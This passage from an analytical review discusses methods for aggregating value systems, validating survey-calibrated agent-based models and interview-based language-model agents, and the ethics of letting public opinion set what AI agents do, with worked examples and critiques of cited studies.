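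The aim is for nobody to have to accept an agreement outside their tolerance. But as described, the program compares the agents' current value systems rather than their original ones, so a series of small moves could take an agent further from its participant's views than the tolerance was meant to allow.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their tolerances implement minimal decision divergence. This is only roughly true, because the tolerances limit how far the numbers can move, and even a small move can change a decision. For example, a commuter with a safety weight of 0.74 who tolerates a change of 0.02 could still end up taking the car.

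They applied the method to 876 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation. Nobody had asked the participants how far they would compromise, so the researchers used the distances between participants to set four levels of tolerance:

| Tolerance | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Larger than a quarter of the distances | 45 |
| Larger than half of them | 8 |
| Larger than three quarters of them | 3 |
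| The largest distance | 1 |

The 45 groups are one large group and many small ones, often with a single member, so they do not represent 45 communities. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups, in which one group ranks becoming a major energy supplier first among the six policies and another ranks it last. A municipality would need to know how many residents each group contains before acting on these rankings.

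To compare their method with Lera-Leri and colleagues' consensus, they calculated each participant's utility from an agreement:

utility = −Σ ((shared number − own number) / (1 − own weight on that value))²

The division makes people more sensitive to differences between the shared score and their own on values they care about. In one of the paper's examples, two friends both rate a private car 3 out of 7 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. A shared score of 4 lowers the first friend's utility by 6.25 and the second's by about 2.

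By this measure, their method did considerably better than the median or the midpoint. But it had a built-in advantage, because it maximises this same measure within each group and because several agreements can always fit people better than one. If each of the 876 participants formed a separate group, the fit would be perfect but there would be no agreement. Because the measure squares the gaps, the single agreement with the highest total utility is also a kind of mean, not the median that Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian. Asking participants whether they accept their group's value system, or testing whether it predicts their future choices, would be more informative.

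For the European countries, the middle tolerance produced two groups. One consists mainly of Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal, and the other mainly of Western European ones. The last row shows Lera-Leri and colleagues' mean with equal influence for each country:

| | Parenthood by homosexual couples, on religiosity | The same, on permissiveness | Divorce, on religiosity | Divorce, on permissiveness |
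|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly Eastern group | −0.62 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| Mainly Western group | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Single consensus | −0.22 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The published text attributes the higher scores to the more religious group. The two groups seem to be swapped, since religious countries such as Georgia and Croatia have some of the lowest scores in the same survey. The single consensus on parenthood lies between two groups that disagree about whether parenthood is good or bad, so reporting both groups is more honest than reporting the mean.

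### Learning the groups from choices

The groups can also come directly from people's choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* uses data on 388 rail travellers in Switzerland, who each chose nine times between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that travellers chose based on three values, which were saving time, saving money and comfort.

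The program learns one set of promotion scores for everyone and a separate set of weights for each group. It assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best explain that traveller's choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members better, and repeats. With a single group, the learned value system matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices. With three groups, it matched 84.5%:

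| Main value | Weight on it | Travellers, on average | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.92 | 262 | 86.5% |
| Saving time | 0.70 | 88 | 79.7% |
| Saving money | 0.89 | 38 | 81.6% |

Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared most about time, compared with 9% of all travellers. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the group that cared most about money, compared with 8% overall. The program had not used the purpose of the trip to form the groups, so this is some evidence that the groups are real. However, they may reflect circumstances more than lasting values, since someone whose employer pays for work trips may still look for cheap tickets on personal ones.

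The label "comfort" is doubtful. With a single group, almost all the weight went to comfort, as if Swiss travellers cared about neither time nor money. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and less time between trains. In the 28% of cases where only one of these was better, the definition did not constrain the program's comfort scores. The researchers suspect that the program set these scores to fit the travellers' choices, so "comfort" may include some of their concern for time and cost.

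A model that predicted directly from the routes, without using the three values, matched about 96% of choices. The weighted sum was therefore considerably less accurate, but people can read its weights. The size of the gap is uncertain because the percentages seem to describe the same choices the researchers used to fit the models, and the more flexible model may have partly memorised them.

The data also did not determine the number of groups. The program always used as many as the researchers allowed. Their own index, which is higher when groups fit their members and differ from one another, gave two groups a higher score, but they chose three because the fit was better.

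Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the approach to sequences of actions and tested it on simulated agents. During training, the program has the agents compare new sequences so that it can correct its estimates where they matter for behaviour. In a simulation with 15 firefighters and five true value systems, it usually found four groups, which matched about 97% of the agents' preferences in new comparisons. With 28 simulated drivers and 14 true value systems, it found between four and six groups and matched about 91%. A few groups can evidently represent many similar value systems, at least when everyone chooses by a weighted sum.

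Both versions give everyone the same promotion scores, so they can represent people who weigh comfort differently but not people who mean opposite things by security. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method can separate such people, but it needs their promotion scores in advance.

### Asking people which principle to use

If the choice of p affects the result, people could have a say in that choice. *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, by Trevorrow and Ajmeri, sets p from people's own views about fairness. They used the 2016 European Social Survey and treated each country as one agent. The values were tradition and having a good time, and the decision was whether to support an EU-wide social benefit scheme. Respondents who agreed that differences in living standards should be small counted as egalitarian, and those who disagreed counted as utilitarian.

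This question is a poor guide to p, because someone can want smaller differences in income without wanting the most unusual value systems to determine the consensus. Choosing p from people's answers also requires a rule for combining those answers, which raises the original problem again. Trevorrow and Ajmeri combine the answers using many values of p, average the results, and select the p whose result is closest to that average.

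On this description, the selected p depends on how the answers are spread out, not on which principle is more popular. If all the egalitarians became utilitarians and all the utilitarians became egalitarians, each combined result and the average would be mirrored, so the same p would still be closest. The method would then fail to do what it was designed for.

The new method gave a p of 2.5 for the survey data. A simpler method, which picks the p whose result is halfway between those for p = 1 and p = ∞, gave 2.2. Each country voted for the consensus closest to its own value system. The new method received 10 votes, the simpler one 7 and the median 4. All the methods gave tradition a weight between 0.35 and 0.37, so the countries were choosing between nearly identical results. The typical gap between a country and the consensus was also larger for the new method (0.114) than for the simpler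 one (0.062).

Trevorrow and Ajmeri also invented eight sets of views about the principles. The simpler method won the most votes in seven of them, and the new method won only when the countries' views about principles strongly supported their own values. These results give little reason to prefer the new method, although asking people how to combine their values is a reasonable idea.

### Adding or multiplying

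The agent can let each person judge the options by their own value system and then look for a fair compromise between their utilities, so people don't need to agree on what security means. The usual rule adds the utilities, which gives the commuter and her neighbour a total of 1.35 for either vehicle. The Nash product multiplies them instead, giving 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.450 for the car and 0.72 × 0.63 = 0.454 for the bus. The bus wins narrowly because the two people's utilities are closer to equal.

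Multiplying utilities instead of adding them avoids part of the problem of comparing utilities between people. If the neighbour cares twice as much as the commuter, her utilities double and the car has the higher sum. Both products also double, so the bus still has the higher one. But the product needs a meaningful zero for each person, usually the utility they would get without an agreement.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule people find fairer. Participants imagined that a health department was considering three proposals that would affect three groups. In one example, the groups were equally large and the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit:

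| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum, and the third has the highest product. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life. Some participants had charts to help them choose the "best compromise" and others did not, with 102 people in each version. When the sum and the product were highest for different proposals, people strongly preferred the one with the higher product. The language models that Moore and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, differed from people in important ways.

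Earlier studies had usually relied on a few hand-picked cases. Moore and colleagues generated scenarios systematically, which also let them measure how often the choice of rule matters. The rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios (0.8%) when every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, but in about 17% when the benefits were random numbers from 1 to 101.

The result doesn't show that people reject adding utilities, because the product ranks options in the same order as the sum of the utilities' logarithms. If the first $50 saved on a visit matters much more to a patient than the next $50, someone who adds up welfare could also choose the third proposal. The scenarios that involve years of life have the same problem, because an extra year may also matter more to people who would otherwise gain almost nothing. The word "compromise" may have encouraged participants to avoid proposals that left one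 group with almost nothing, and they might have answered differently if asked which proposal was best.

The result also depends on what each group starts with. If every group received another $50 under every proposal, the second proposal would have the higher product (1,162,851 versus 1,030,301), even though the differences between the proposals would not change. An agent that multiplies utilities therefore needs a defensible estimate of what each person would have without the agreement, which a value survey does not measure.

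## Testing calibrated agents against real behaviour

A modeller can score a survey, turn the scores into weights and merge the weights into a shared value system without checking whether the agents behave like the people surveyed. How closely the agents can match those people's behaviour depends partly on how strongly people's stated values are linked to what they do.

### Values and behaviour in 25 countries

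In *The (re)genesis of values*, Miles (2015) used the second round of the European Social Survey to measure this link for 15 kinds of behaviour, including voting, political activism, divorce and caring for people outside one's household. He reduced Schwartz's values to two dimensions, self-transcendence (as opposed to self-enhancement) and conservation (as opposed to openness to change), and estimated the effect of each on every behaviour in each of 25 countries. To reduce the influence of other factors, he compared only respondents who were similar in happiness, trust, political orientation and other respects.

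In the average country, at least one of the two dimensions predicted 59% of the behaviours, with a range from 27% in Hungary to 87% in Germany. Chance alone would produce about 10%, because each behaviour is tested twice at the usual 5% significance level. But these percentages count links of any strength, and most of the links were weak. The effect of self-transcendence on caring for people outside one's household ranged from zero to 0.18 across countries, and even 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the differences between people.

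For six behaviours, including voting, divorce and acting dishonestly, the same value was linked to more of the behaviour in some countries and less of it in others. An agent with weights estimated in one country could therefore respond in the wrong direction in another. Values predicted a wider range of behaviours in countries with more personal freedom, as one would expect if people need some freedom to act on their values.

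Respondents reported their own behaviour, which probably makes the link between their values and behaviour look stronger than it is. According to *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, values match reported behaviour more closely than actual behaviour, partly because people want to appear consistent.

Some meta-analyses have found stronger links. One examined what protects young people from antisocial behaviour. The most protective factors, which included self-transcendence values, had correlations stronger than −0.20, so each explained more than 4% of the variance. A 2026 meta-analysis of 85 studies of tourists found effect sizes of at least 0.50 for concern about nature, but it covered intentions as well as behaviour.

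A correlation of 0.50 is probably too high for everyday behaviour. Another meta-analysis found that different environmentally friendly behaviours correlate at only 0.16 with each other. If concern for nature were the only cause these behaviours shared, it would correlate at about 0.4 with each of them, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They probably share other causes too, such as income or owning a house, which would usually make the correlation with concern for nature lower than 0.4.

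The direction of the link is more dependable for behaviour that helps or harms others. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024) combined four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries. People who cared more about others generally helped and volunteered more, and were less involved in theft and violence.

### Which values matter most

Some values predict behaviour better than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found strong links to behaviour for stimulation and tradition, moderate links for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and marginal links for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Nearly everyone locks their front door, for example, whether or not they rate security highly, so the behaviour reveals little about the value. Models of commuters that rely on a security score are therefore likely to predict behaviour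 poorly.

Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, proposed that a value is more closely related to behaviour among people who consider it very important. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found the same pattern for behaviour one and two years later, in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults.

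If this is right, modellers should be careful about turning ratings into weights in equal steps. Moving from "not like me" to "a little like me" may change a person's behaviour far less than moving from "like me" to "very much like me". Equal steps would then give too much influence to values that people consider unimportant.

However, a weak correlation between values and behaviour doesn't mean that the weights are wrong. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* lists lack of money, lack of time and institutional limits among the things that stop people from acting on their values. A woman who cares deeply about nature may drive because no bus serves her village, and an agent with her weights would also drive if its options didn't include a bus. A test of the whole utility function should therefore include people's options and beliefs as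 well as their values.

### Weak for one person, useful for many

Suppose half the residents of a region care more than average about the environment. Of these, 60% take the bus, compared with 40% of the others. This is a correlation of 0.2. If we guess that everyone in the first group takes the bus and no one in the second does, we will be right 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

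If 70% of the 10,000 people in a district care more than average about the environment, we should expect 5,400 bus riders, compared with 4,600 in a district of the same size where 30% care that much. Individual prediction errors largely cancel out, so chance would rarely move either total by more than 100. The weak link between environmental concern and bus use therefore reliably predicts which district needs more buses, though it barely helps predict whether one resident will ride.

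This works only if the deviations are independent. If the second district has no bus stop, everyone there deviates in the same direction, and adding residents doesn't help. Differences in how people in two countries answer surveys don't cancel out either.

Errors about individuals can also matter when agents influence one another. In the office with the parking rule, a model with the right average threshold could still wrongly predict whether one newcomer would end compliance.

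### Three towns with the same traffic

Calibration sets a model's numbers to match data, and validation checks the calibrated model against data not used in calibration. Mercuur and colleagues' bargaining agents, for example, closely matched human averages, but the researchers had chosen the agents' weights to produce that match.

Zhang and Vorobeychik reviewed 43 studies that used data to build agent-based models of how innovations spread, and found that rigorous validation on independent data was uncommon. Several models of farming in Chile, Uganda and Thailand were built and validated with the same data. One, a model of Thai litchi orchards, matched overall behaviour reasonably well but didn't capture what individual farmers did.

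A good match to totals is weak evidence because many sets of weights can produce it. Imagine three towns where people score the car and the bus as the commuter does, so a person drives if her weight on safety is above 0.75. In each town, 40% of people drive:

- In Ashby, 40% of people have a safety weight of 0.9 and the rest have 0.6.
- In Brook, 40% have a safety weight of 0.78 and the rest have 0.6.
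- In Colne, everyone has a safety weight of 0.85 and would rather drive, but 60% follow a norm of leaving the parking spaces to others. For them, driving costs 0.1 in utility.

A modeller who knows only that 40% of people drive can't tell which town she is looking at. The difference appears when something changes:

| | Now | Safety score of the bus rises from 0.60 to 0.65 | New car park makes the norm unnecessary |
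|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 40% drive | 40% | 40% |
| Brook | 40% drive | 0% | 40% |
| Colne | 40% drive | 40% | 100% |

The safer bus raises the weight at which people prefer to drive from 0.75 to 0.80, so all of Brook's drivers switch to the bus. In Colne, the norm had been stopping 60% of people from driving. A council that calibrated a model of Ashby to Colne's traffic would badly underestimate the effect of a car park.

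More years of the same totals wouldn't help if nothing changed in those years. Zhang and Vorobeychik add that agent-based models can react sharply to small changes in their parameters, so even a model with few parameters can overfit, matching the details of past data but predicting new data badly.

### Better tests

The simplest remedy is to hold back some of the data. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into several parts, calibrate the model on all but one, test it on the remaining part and repeat until every part has been used for testing. For forecasts, Zhang and Vorobeychik recommend calibrating the model on earlier data and testing it on later data.

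Even this wouldn't distinguish the three towns if the later data came from the same situation. Data on individuals would help more. If the modeller asked people in Colne why they took the bus, or offered some of them a guaranteed parking space, she would find out about the norm. She could also compare the model with several patterns, such as how the share of drivers varies by age, neighbourhood and time of day. A set of weights that matches the overall share by accident is unlikely to match all of these.

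Zhang and colleagues modelled the adoption of rooftop solar panels in San Diego County. Using only the earlier part of their data, they estimated each household's probability of buying panels from its characteristics and from purchases nearby. They then simulated the later period and compared the results with actual purchases. The model forecast adoption well for individual households and for the county.

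They also calibrated a rival model by Palmer and colleagues to the total number of purchases in the same data. The comparison suggested that this had overfitted the model to past totals. The result supports calibrating agents on individual decisions, although the reviewers were judging their own group's work. The test also did not assess weights from value surveys, because the agents' behaviour came from household data and purchase records.

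Nouri and colleagues came closer to testing survey-based values, with bargaining agents whose weights came from Hofstede's country scores. The agents predicted offers less accurately than guessing the same offer for every country would have.

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain numbers matter. In one version, Morris screening, the modeller changes one number at a time from many starting points and records how far the result moves. Another version uses Sobol indices to calculate how much of the variation in the results comes from each number, alone or in combination with others. In Brook, raising the drivers' safety weight from 0.78 to 0.81 would keep all of them in their cars after the bus improved. The council would then know that it needed a better estimate of that weight, though the analysis wouldn't show which value is correct.

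Modellers can also treat a survey score as a range of possible weights. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (Garrone, 2025) recommends using surveys to set priors, which are starting estimates with a stated uncertainty, instead of fixed rules. For example, a resident's agent might drive if her safety weight is above 0.75 and otherwise take the bus. If her estimated weight is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.05, an agent with a fixed weight always takes the bus. With a normal prior, there is a 27% chance that her weight is above 0.75, so the agent drives in about 27% of simulations. If the modeller later sees her driving, the higher weights become more likely.

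Priors make the problem of the three towns visible, but they don't solve it. A modeller who considers all three descriptions possible would predict that between 0% and 40% of people will drive after the bus improves. This range is less convenient than a single number, but it shows how little the council could learn from the traffic count.

### Agents built from interviews

Researchers can also give a language model a description of a person instead of weights for values such as security. The prompt contains the person's survey answers or an interview transcript, followed by a new question and an instruction to answer as that person would. This is called conditioning, and it does not change the model's parameters.

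The best-known test appears in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, took a personality test, played games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, the personality test and the games.

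The original 2024 version became known for its 85% figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that agents were 85% as accurate at matching their person's answers as people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later, so the figure is not the share of answers that matched. Agents given only a person's demographics, such as age and gender, reached about 70% on the same scale.

A 2026 revision repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported the accuracy directly. For the games, the table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better:

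| Prediction based on | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Error in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Survey | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey and interview | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

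Demographic agents were barely more accurate on the survey than always guessing the most common answer. Agents with both the survey and the interview closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. This figure is more informative than agents' accuracy divided by people's consistency, because always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on that ratio.

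An agent could in principle predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them. Someone who would say yes to a question on eight days out of ten gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time, but an agent that always predicts yes for her is right 80% of the time.

Park and colleagues withheld the answers they wanted to predict and removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions, so the agents had to do more than copy. Even so, the interviews contained the answers to about one question in ten and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

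When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, the agents' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With bullet-point summaries instead of transcripts, it was 68.7%, so the agents relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, did as well as the best prompted agents. They matched 72.6% of answers using people's demographics and other survey answers, without the interviews. But they had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question, so unlike a language model, they can't predict answers to a question nobody has answered yet. This is the language model's main advantage here.

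Developers can combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. The model reached 75.2%, compared with 62.2% when the training used only demographics.

### Too little variation and too much consistency

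Agents can predict individuals well without forming a realistic population. The standard deviation of demographic agents' answers was 70% as large as that of people's answers. Adding the survey and interview raised this to 87%. The missing variation would matter in the office with the parking rule, because a simulation whose agents are too similar may miss the few people who start or stop a chain reaction.

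The agents' opinions also follow political ideology too closely. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 in the human sample, 0.57 for demographic agents and 0.38 for agents with both sources. A simulated town hall would therefore contain too many consistent liberals and conservatives, and too few people who agree with liberals on some questions and conservatives on others.

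If agents' answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire correlate with one another more strongly than people's do, the same score may not mean the same thing for an agent as for a person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests for this problem in personality scores, comparing agents with people using the measurement invariance tests that researchers use to compare countries.

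Accuracy also differs between groups. Park and colleagues measured the gap between the groups whose answers the agents predicted best and worst:

| Groups compared by | Gap, demographics only | Gap, survey and interview | Gap in people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 points | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Some of the remaining gap probably exists because some groups answer less consistently. But the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Agents given only the interview also had a gap by race 1.8 points wider than that of demographic agents. More information about a person therefore doesn't necessarily make a simulation fairer.

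### Predicting what people do

The agents did much worse when money was at stake. Participants played five games, including the dictator game and a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Predicting that every participant would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and agents with both the survey and the interview did no better, with an error of 0.29. Demographic agents followed the pattern of people's choices more closely than the agents with both sources did.

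People's own choices were stable, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sessions, so random behaviour can't explain the failure. The agents chose the highest-paying option more often than people did, and adding the survey and interview didn't reduce this bias. Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, but the model then gave nearly everyone the same, overly generous answer.

The results suggest that what people say about themselves predicts their other self-reports much better than it predicts their behaviour. Value surveys share this weakness, because saying that fairness matters doesn't show how much of $10 a person would give up for it. Park and colleagues suggest asking people how they would divide money between themselves and others, which would add some information about trade-offs.

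The five experiments tested whether the agents react to a change as people do. In one, researchers varied whether someone had caused harm on purpose and asked how much blame that person deserved. Across the experiments, the agents' effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with people's, so the agents largely distinguished strong effects from weak ones. But they overreacted, with the typical effect 8.2 times as large as the human one for demographic agents and 4.9 times for agents with both sources.

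Dividing the agents' effects by 4.9 wouldn't fix this, because that number is the median across only five experiments. In an experiment that had no significant effect on people, demographic agents showed a positive effect and survey agents showed a negative one.

### From Americans to Europeans

Park and colleagues' participants were all American and spoke in English. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a language model on published results from about 40 European countries, with more than 12 million sets of answers from groups such as women over 65 in one region. The model starts from the national result for a question and predicts how a group will differ from it, rather than imitating individuals.

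On 278 questions that were not in the training data, an average of 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real result. The error was 5.1% for a statistical model that adds each group's usual difference from the national result, and 5.6% for using the national result alone. Even the national result was close, because most groups don't differ much from their country as a whole.

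The advantage was smaller or absent on other tests. On a sample of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3% without special training for the task, compared with 4.7% for Imam's model. On surveys from after the release of the language model that Imam started from, Imam's model had an error of 4.6%, while assuming that each group still differed from the national result by the same amount as before gave 4.1%. On a transit operator's survey, an earlier version had an error of 6.2% with its adjustments, compared with 5.1% for the reference alone. Imam's solution is to test the adjustments on part of each new survey and drop them where they don't help.

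Prompted models may also rely too heavily on a person's country. Imam cites a 2026 study of the European Social Survey in which the models' answers reflected assumptions based on the respondent's country, and further details about the person did not change those assumptions. If so, an agent for a devout Czech might still answer like a typical, much less religious Czech, however often her survey mentions church.

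### Reading the weights

People can inspect explicit weights. If the commuter's agent takes the bus, she can see that her weight on low cost outweighed a small difference in safety. She can object that 0.4 is too high, change it and see what happens. Garrone considers this ability to challenge a model essential in public policy, and proposes writing the model's rules and causal assumptions in a form that people can read.

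An interview-based agent has no number for her to correct. She could add a sentence to her transcript, such as "I would pay more for a safer journey", and ask the agent again, but she couldn't tell how much the sentence should count. If she asks the agent to explain its choice, it generates more text, which may not describe what produced the answer.

A modeller can estimate an agent's approximate weights by giving it a choice survey. If the agent chooses between many journeys that differ in safety and cost, a logit model can estimate how it trades one for the other, as with human respondents. The commuter could then compare these weights with her own. However, the weights would apply only to the kinds of journeys in the survey, and a new version of the language model might have different weights. Park and colleagues found that demographic agents with Claude Opus 5.5 lacked variation, but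 that an older model, GPT-4o, showed little of this problem.

Visible weights can still be wrong. The model of Ashby is easy to read, but it would mislead the council in Colne. Inspection helps only if someone who knows the town notices that the model has no parking norm.

### When a policy changes the situation

An explicit model should have an advantage when circumstances change, because the modeller can change one part and leave the others alone. If a city makes buses safer, she raises the bus's safety score and keeps people's weights the same. This works if the weights describe real trade-offs and the policy changes only things the model includes. A model with no term for crowding can't predict how commuters will react to a crowded bus.

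A language model can respond to circumstances that no modeller thought of if the prompt describes them, such as a closed metro line, a replacement bus that leaves from another street and a child who has to reach school by eight. The answer may take all of this into account, but it is hard to know whether the size of the reaction is right.

Imam tried both kinds of model on a planned metro closure. In a transport simulation, the closure affected 1,425 riders, who represented about 28,300 residents. A conventional estimate, which assumes that trips fall by about 5% when travel time rises by 10%, implied that 9.3% of the riders would drive, travel less or travel at another time. When the language model was run without this estimate, 45% changed their behaviour, and the length of the delay made hardly any difference. When the model started from the estimate and adjusted it, 11.8% changed their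 behaviour, and this share rose with the length of the delay.

The language model also predicted that riders under 40 would change their behaviour more than older riders, a difference the conventional estimate leaves out. Using both seems sensible, since the conventional estimate keeps the overall reaction within plausible limits and the language model can help identify who will react most. But the closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody knows whether the adjustments improve the estimate. The simulation also doesn't recalculate traffic after people change their plans, so it leaves out riders who might return because the trains are emptier.

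Imam founded the company that develops the platform, which is a reason to want a test he can't influence. He has recorded the prediction and its scoring rule in a form that would reveal any later change, and he plans to compare the prediction with what riders do. A modeller who uses explicit weights could record a prediction for the same closure in the same way. Comparing both predictions with what riders do would show how well each approach predicts a change in real behaviour, which further survey answers can't show.

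## Whether surveyed values should settle what an agent does

A model could predict exactly how riders will react to a metro closure without showing whether the city should close the line. This difference between predicting what people will do and deciding what should be done matters most when a population accepts something wrong. Suppose most landlords in a town turn away unmarried couples, and most residents approve. A simulated landlord should do the same. But if a letting website gives the same utility function to an AI system that screens applicants, the system will unfairly turn away real couples, however accurate the function is.

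### From is to ought

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, relies on the distinction between facts and values. What people do or believe does not by itself show what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Written out, the argument for the screening system would be:

1. Most residents approve of turning away unmarried couples.
2. The agent ought to do what most residents approve of.
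3. So the agent ought to turn away unmarried couples.

A survey can establish the first premise. The second is a moral claim, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Asking residents whether agents should follow majority opinion wouldn't establish that claim, because treating a majority "yes" as decisive already assumes that majority opinion settles such questions.

Modellers also make moral judgements before anyone answers a question. In *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues show how a model of a city's water supply might represent social justice. Their indicators include the share of income that households spend on utilities and the share of households that use less than 100 litres of water per person a day. A household may use little water because it is poor or because it is careful,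 so a modeller who treats low use as a sign of injustice has made a judgement that no respondent made. Perello-Moragues and colleagues warn that, at worst, such models may lead decision-makers to abdicate their responsibility.

*The Ethics of Computer Modeling and Simulation* (Shults, Wildman and Dignum, 2018) describes a simulation that Shults uses in a moral argument. Each simulated person had the characteristics of a respondent to the International Social Survey Programme, a survey of many countries. The modellers calibrated the simulation to changes in religious belief and practice in 11 countries from 1990 to 2000. They used it to predict changes in 22 countries over the next decade, with up to three times the accuracy of a linear regression. Agents became less religious as they dealt with more educated agents.

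Shults argues that if we want to improve the well-being of future generations, we ought to promote secularism, and that such models can help. A church could use the same simulation to work out how to keep its members. Shults states his moral premise openly, so he doesn't jump straight from is to ought. But the accuracy of the simulation does not support his other premise, that secularism improves well-being. For that he relies on separate research, including findings that less religious countries are happier and have fewer murders. That correlation could also arise because people in safe and prosperous countries become less religious.

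### Legitimacy, disagreement and doubt

There are still good reasons to give people's views some authority. Gabriel points out that voting treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. It can also make a rule legitimate, which a good argument alone cannot do. He thinks this matters most for systems that make decisions for a whole country.

However, a value survey is a poor substitute for a vote. Someone who ticks "like me" for a person who wants a strong state has not authorised an agent to move money from libraries to the police. Unlike voters, who know what they are deciding, respondents usually don't know that a modeller will turn their answers into weights. The energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân came closer to a vote, because residents knew they were advising their municipality on energy policy.

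Gabriel's main argument builds on the philosopher John Rawls's view that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live, however long they argue. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't prove it to everyone, so building it into powerful AI would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. One person may support a right to health care because she thinks life is sacred, and another because it reduces suffering.

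An overlapping consensus has to be acceptable to everyone, while the mean of several value systems does not. A survey looking for one would have to ask which rules people could live with as well as which they prefer. A consensus also requires people to mean the same thing by the words they agree on. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what those principles mean. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

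Rawls also proposed choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be in an unmarried couple has a reason to reject the screening rule, even if 90% of residents approve of it. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and that they might give priority to the worst off. Survey respondents know who they are, so their answers don't show what they would choose behind the veil.

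Moral uncertainty is another reason to consult the public. If nobody knows which moral view is right, the judgement of many people may be better evidence than that of one developer. If 1,001 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is almost certain to be right. But people who learned the same prejudice make the same mistake, and surveying more of them doesn't help. Gabriel notes that past societies accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

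A designer could instead assign probabilities to moral views and choose the option with the best expected result. Suppose she gives a 70% chance to the view that turning away couples is a harmless convenience, worth +1, and a 30% chance to the view that it is a serious wrong, worth −10. The expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the agent should not turn couples away, even though she thinks doing so is probably harmless. This calculation needs a common scale for different moral views, which is at least as hard to justify as a common scale for different people. Gabriel adds that people who disagree about morality will also disagree about the probabilities, so the designer would still be imposing her own.

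### Which preferences count

Even someone who wants an agent to follow public opinion may not want it to count every preference. Gabriel describes several kinds that cause trouble:

| Kind of preference | Example | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | A commuter avoids the bus because she has read false accident figures | Use the preference she would have if she knew the facts |
| Adaptive | A woman who has never had the chance to study says she doesn't need to | Ask what she would want if she had real alternatives |
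| Hostile | A man wants his neighbour to lose his job | Ignore it |
| About other people's lives | A resident doesn't want the two men next door to marry | Count only effects on the resident's own life |

In a sum of utilities, many weak preferences about other people's lives can outweigh those people's own interests. Suppose two men would each gain 1 from marrying, and 30 neighbours would each lose 0.1 because they disapprove. The total is 2 − 3 = −1, so an agent that maximises the total would prevent the marriage.

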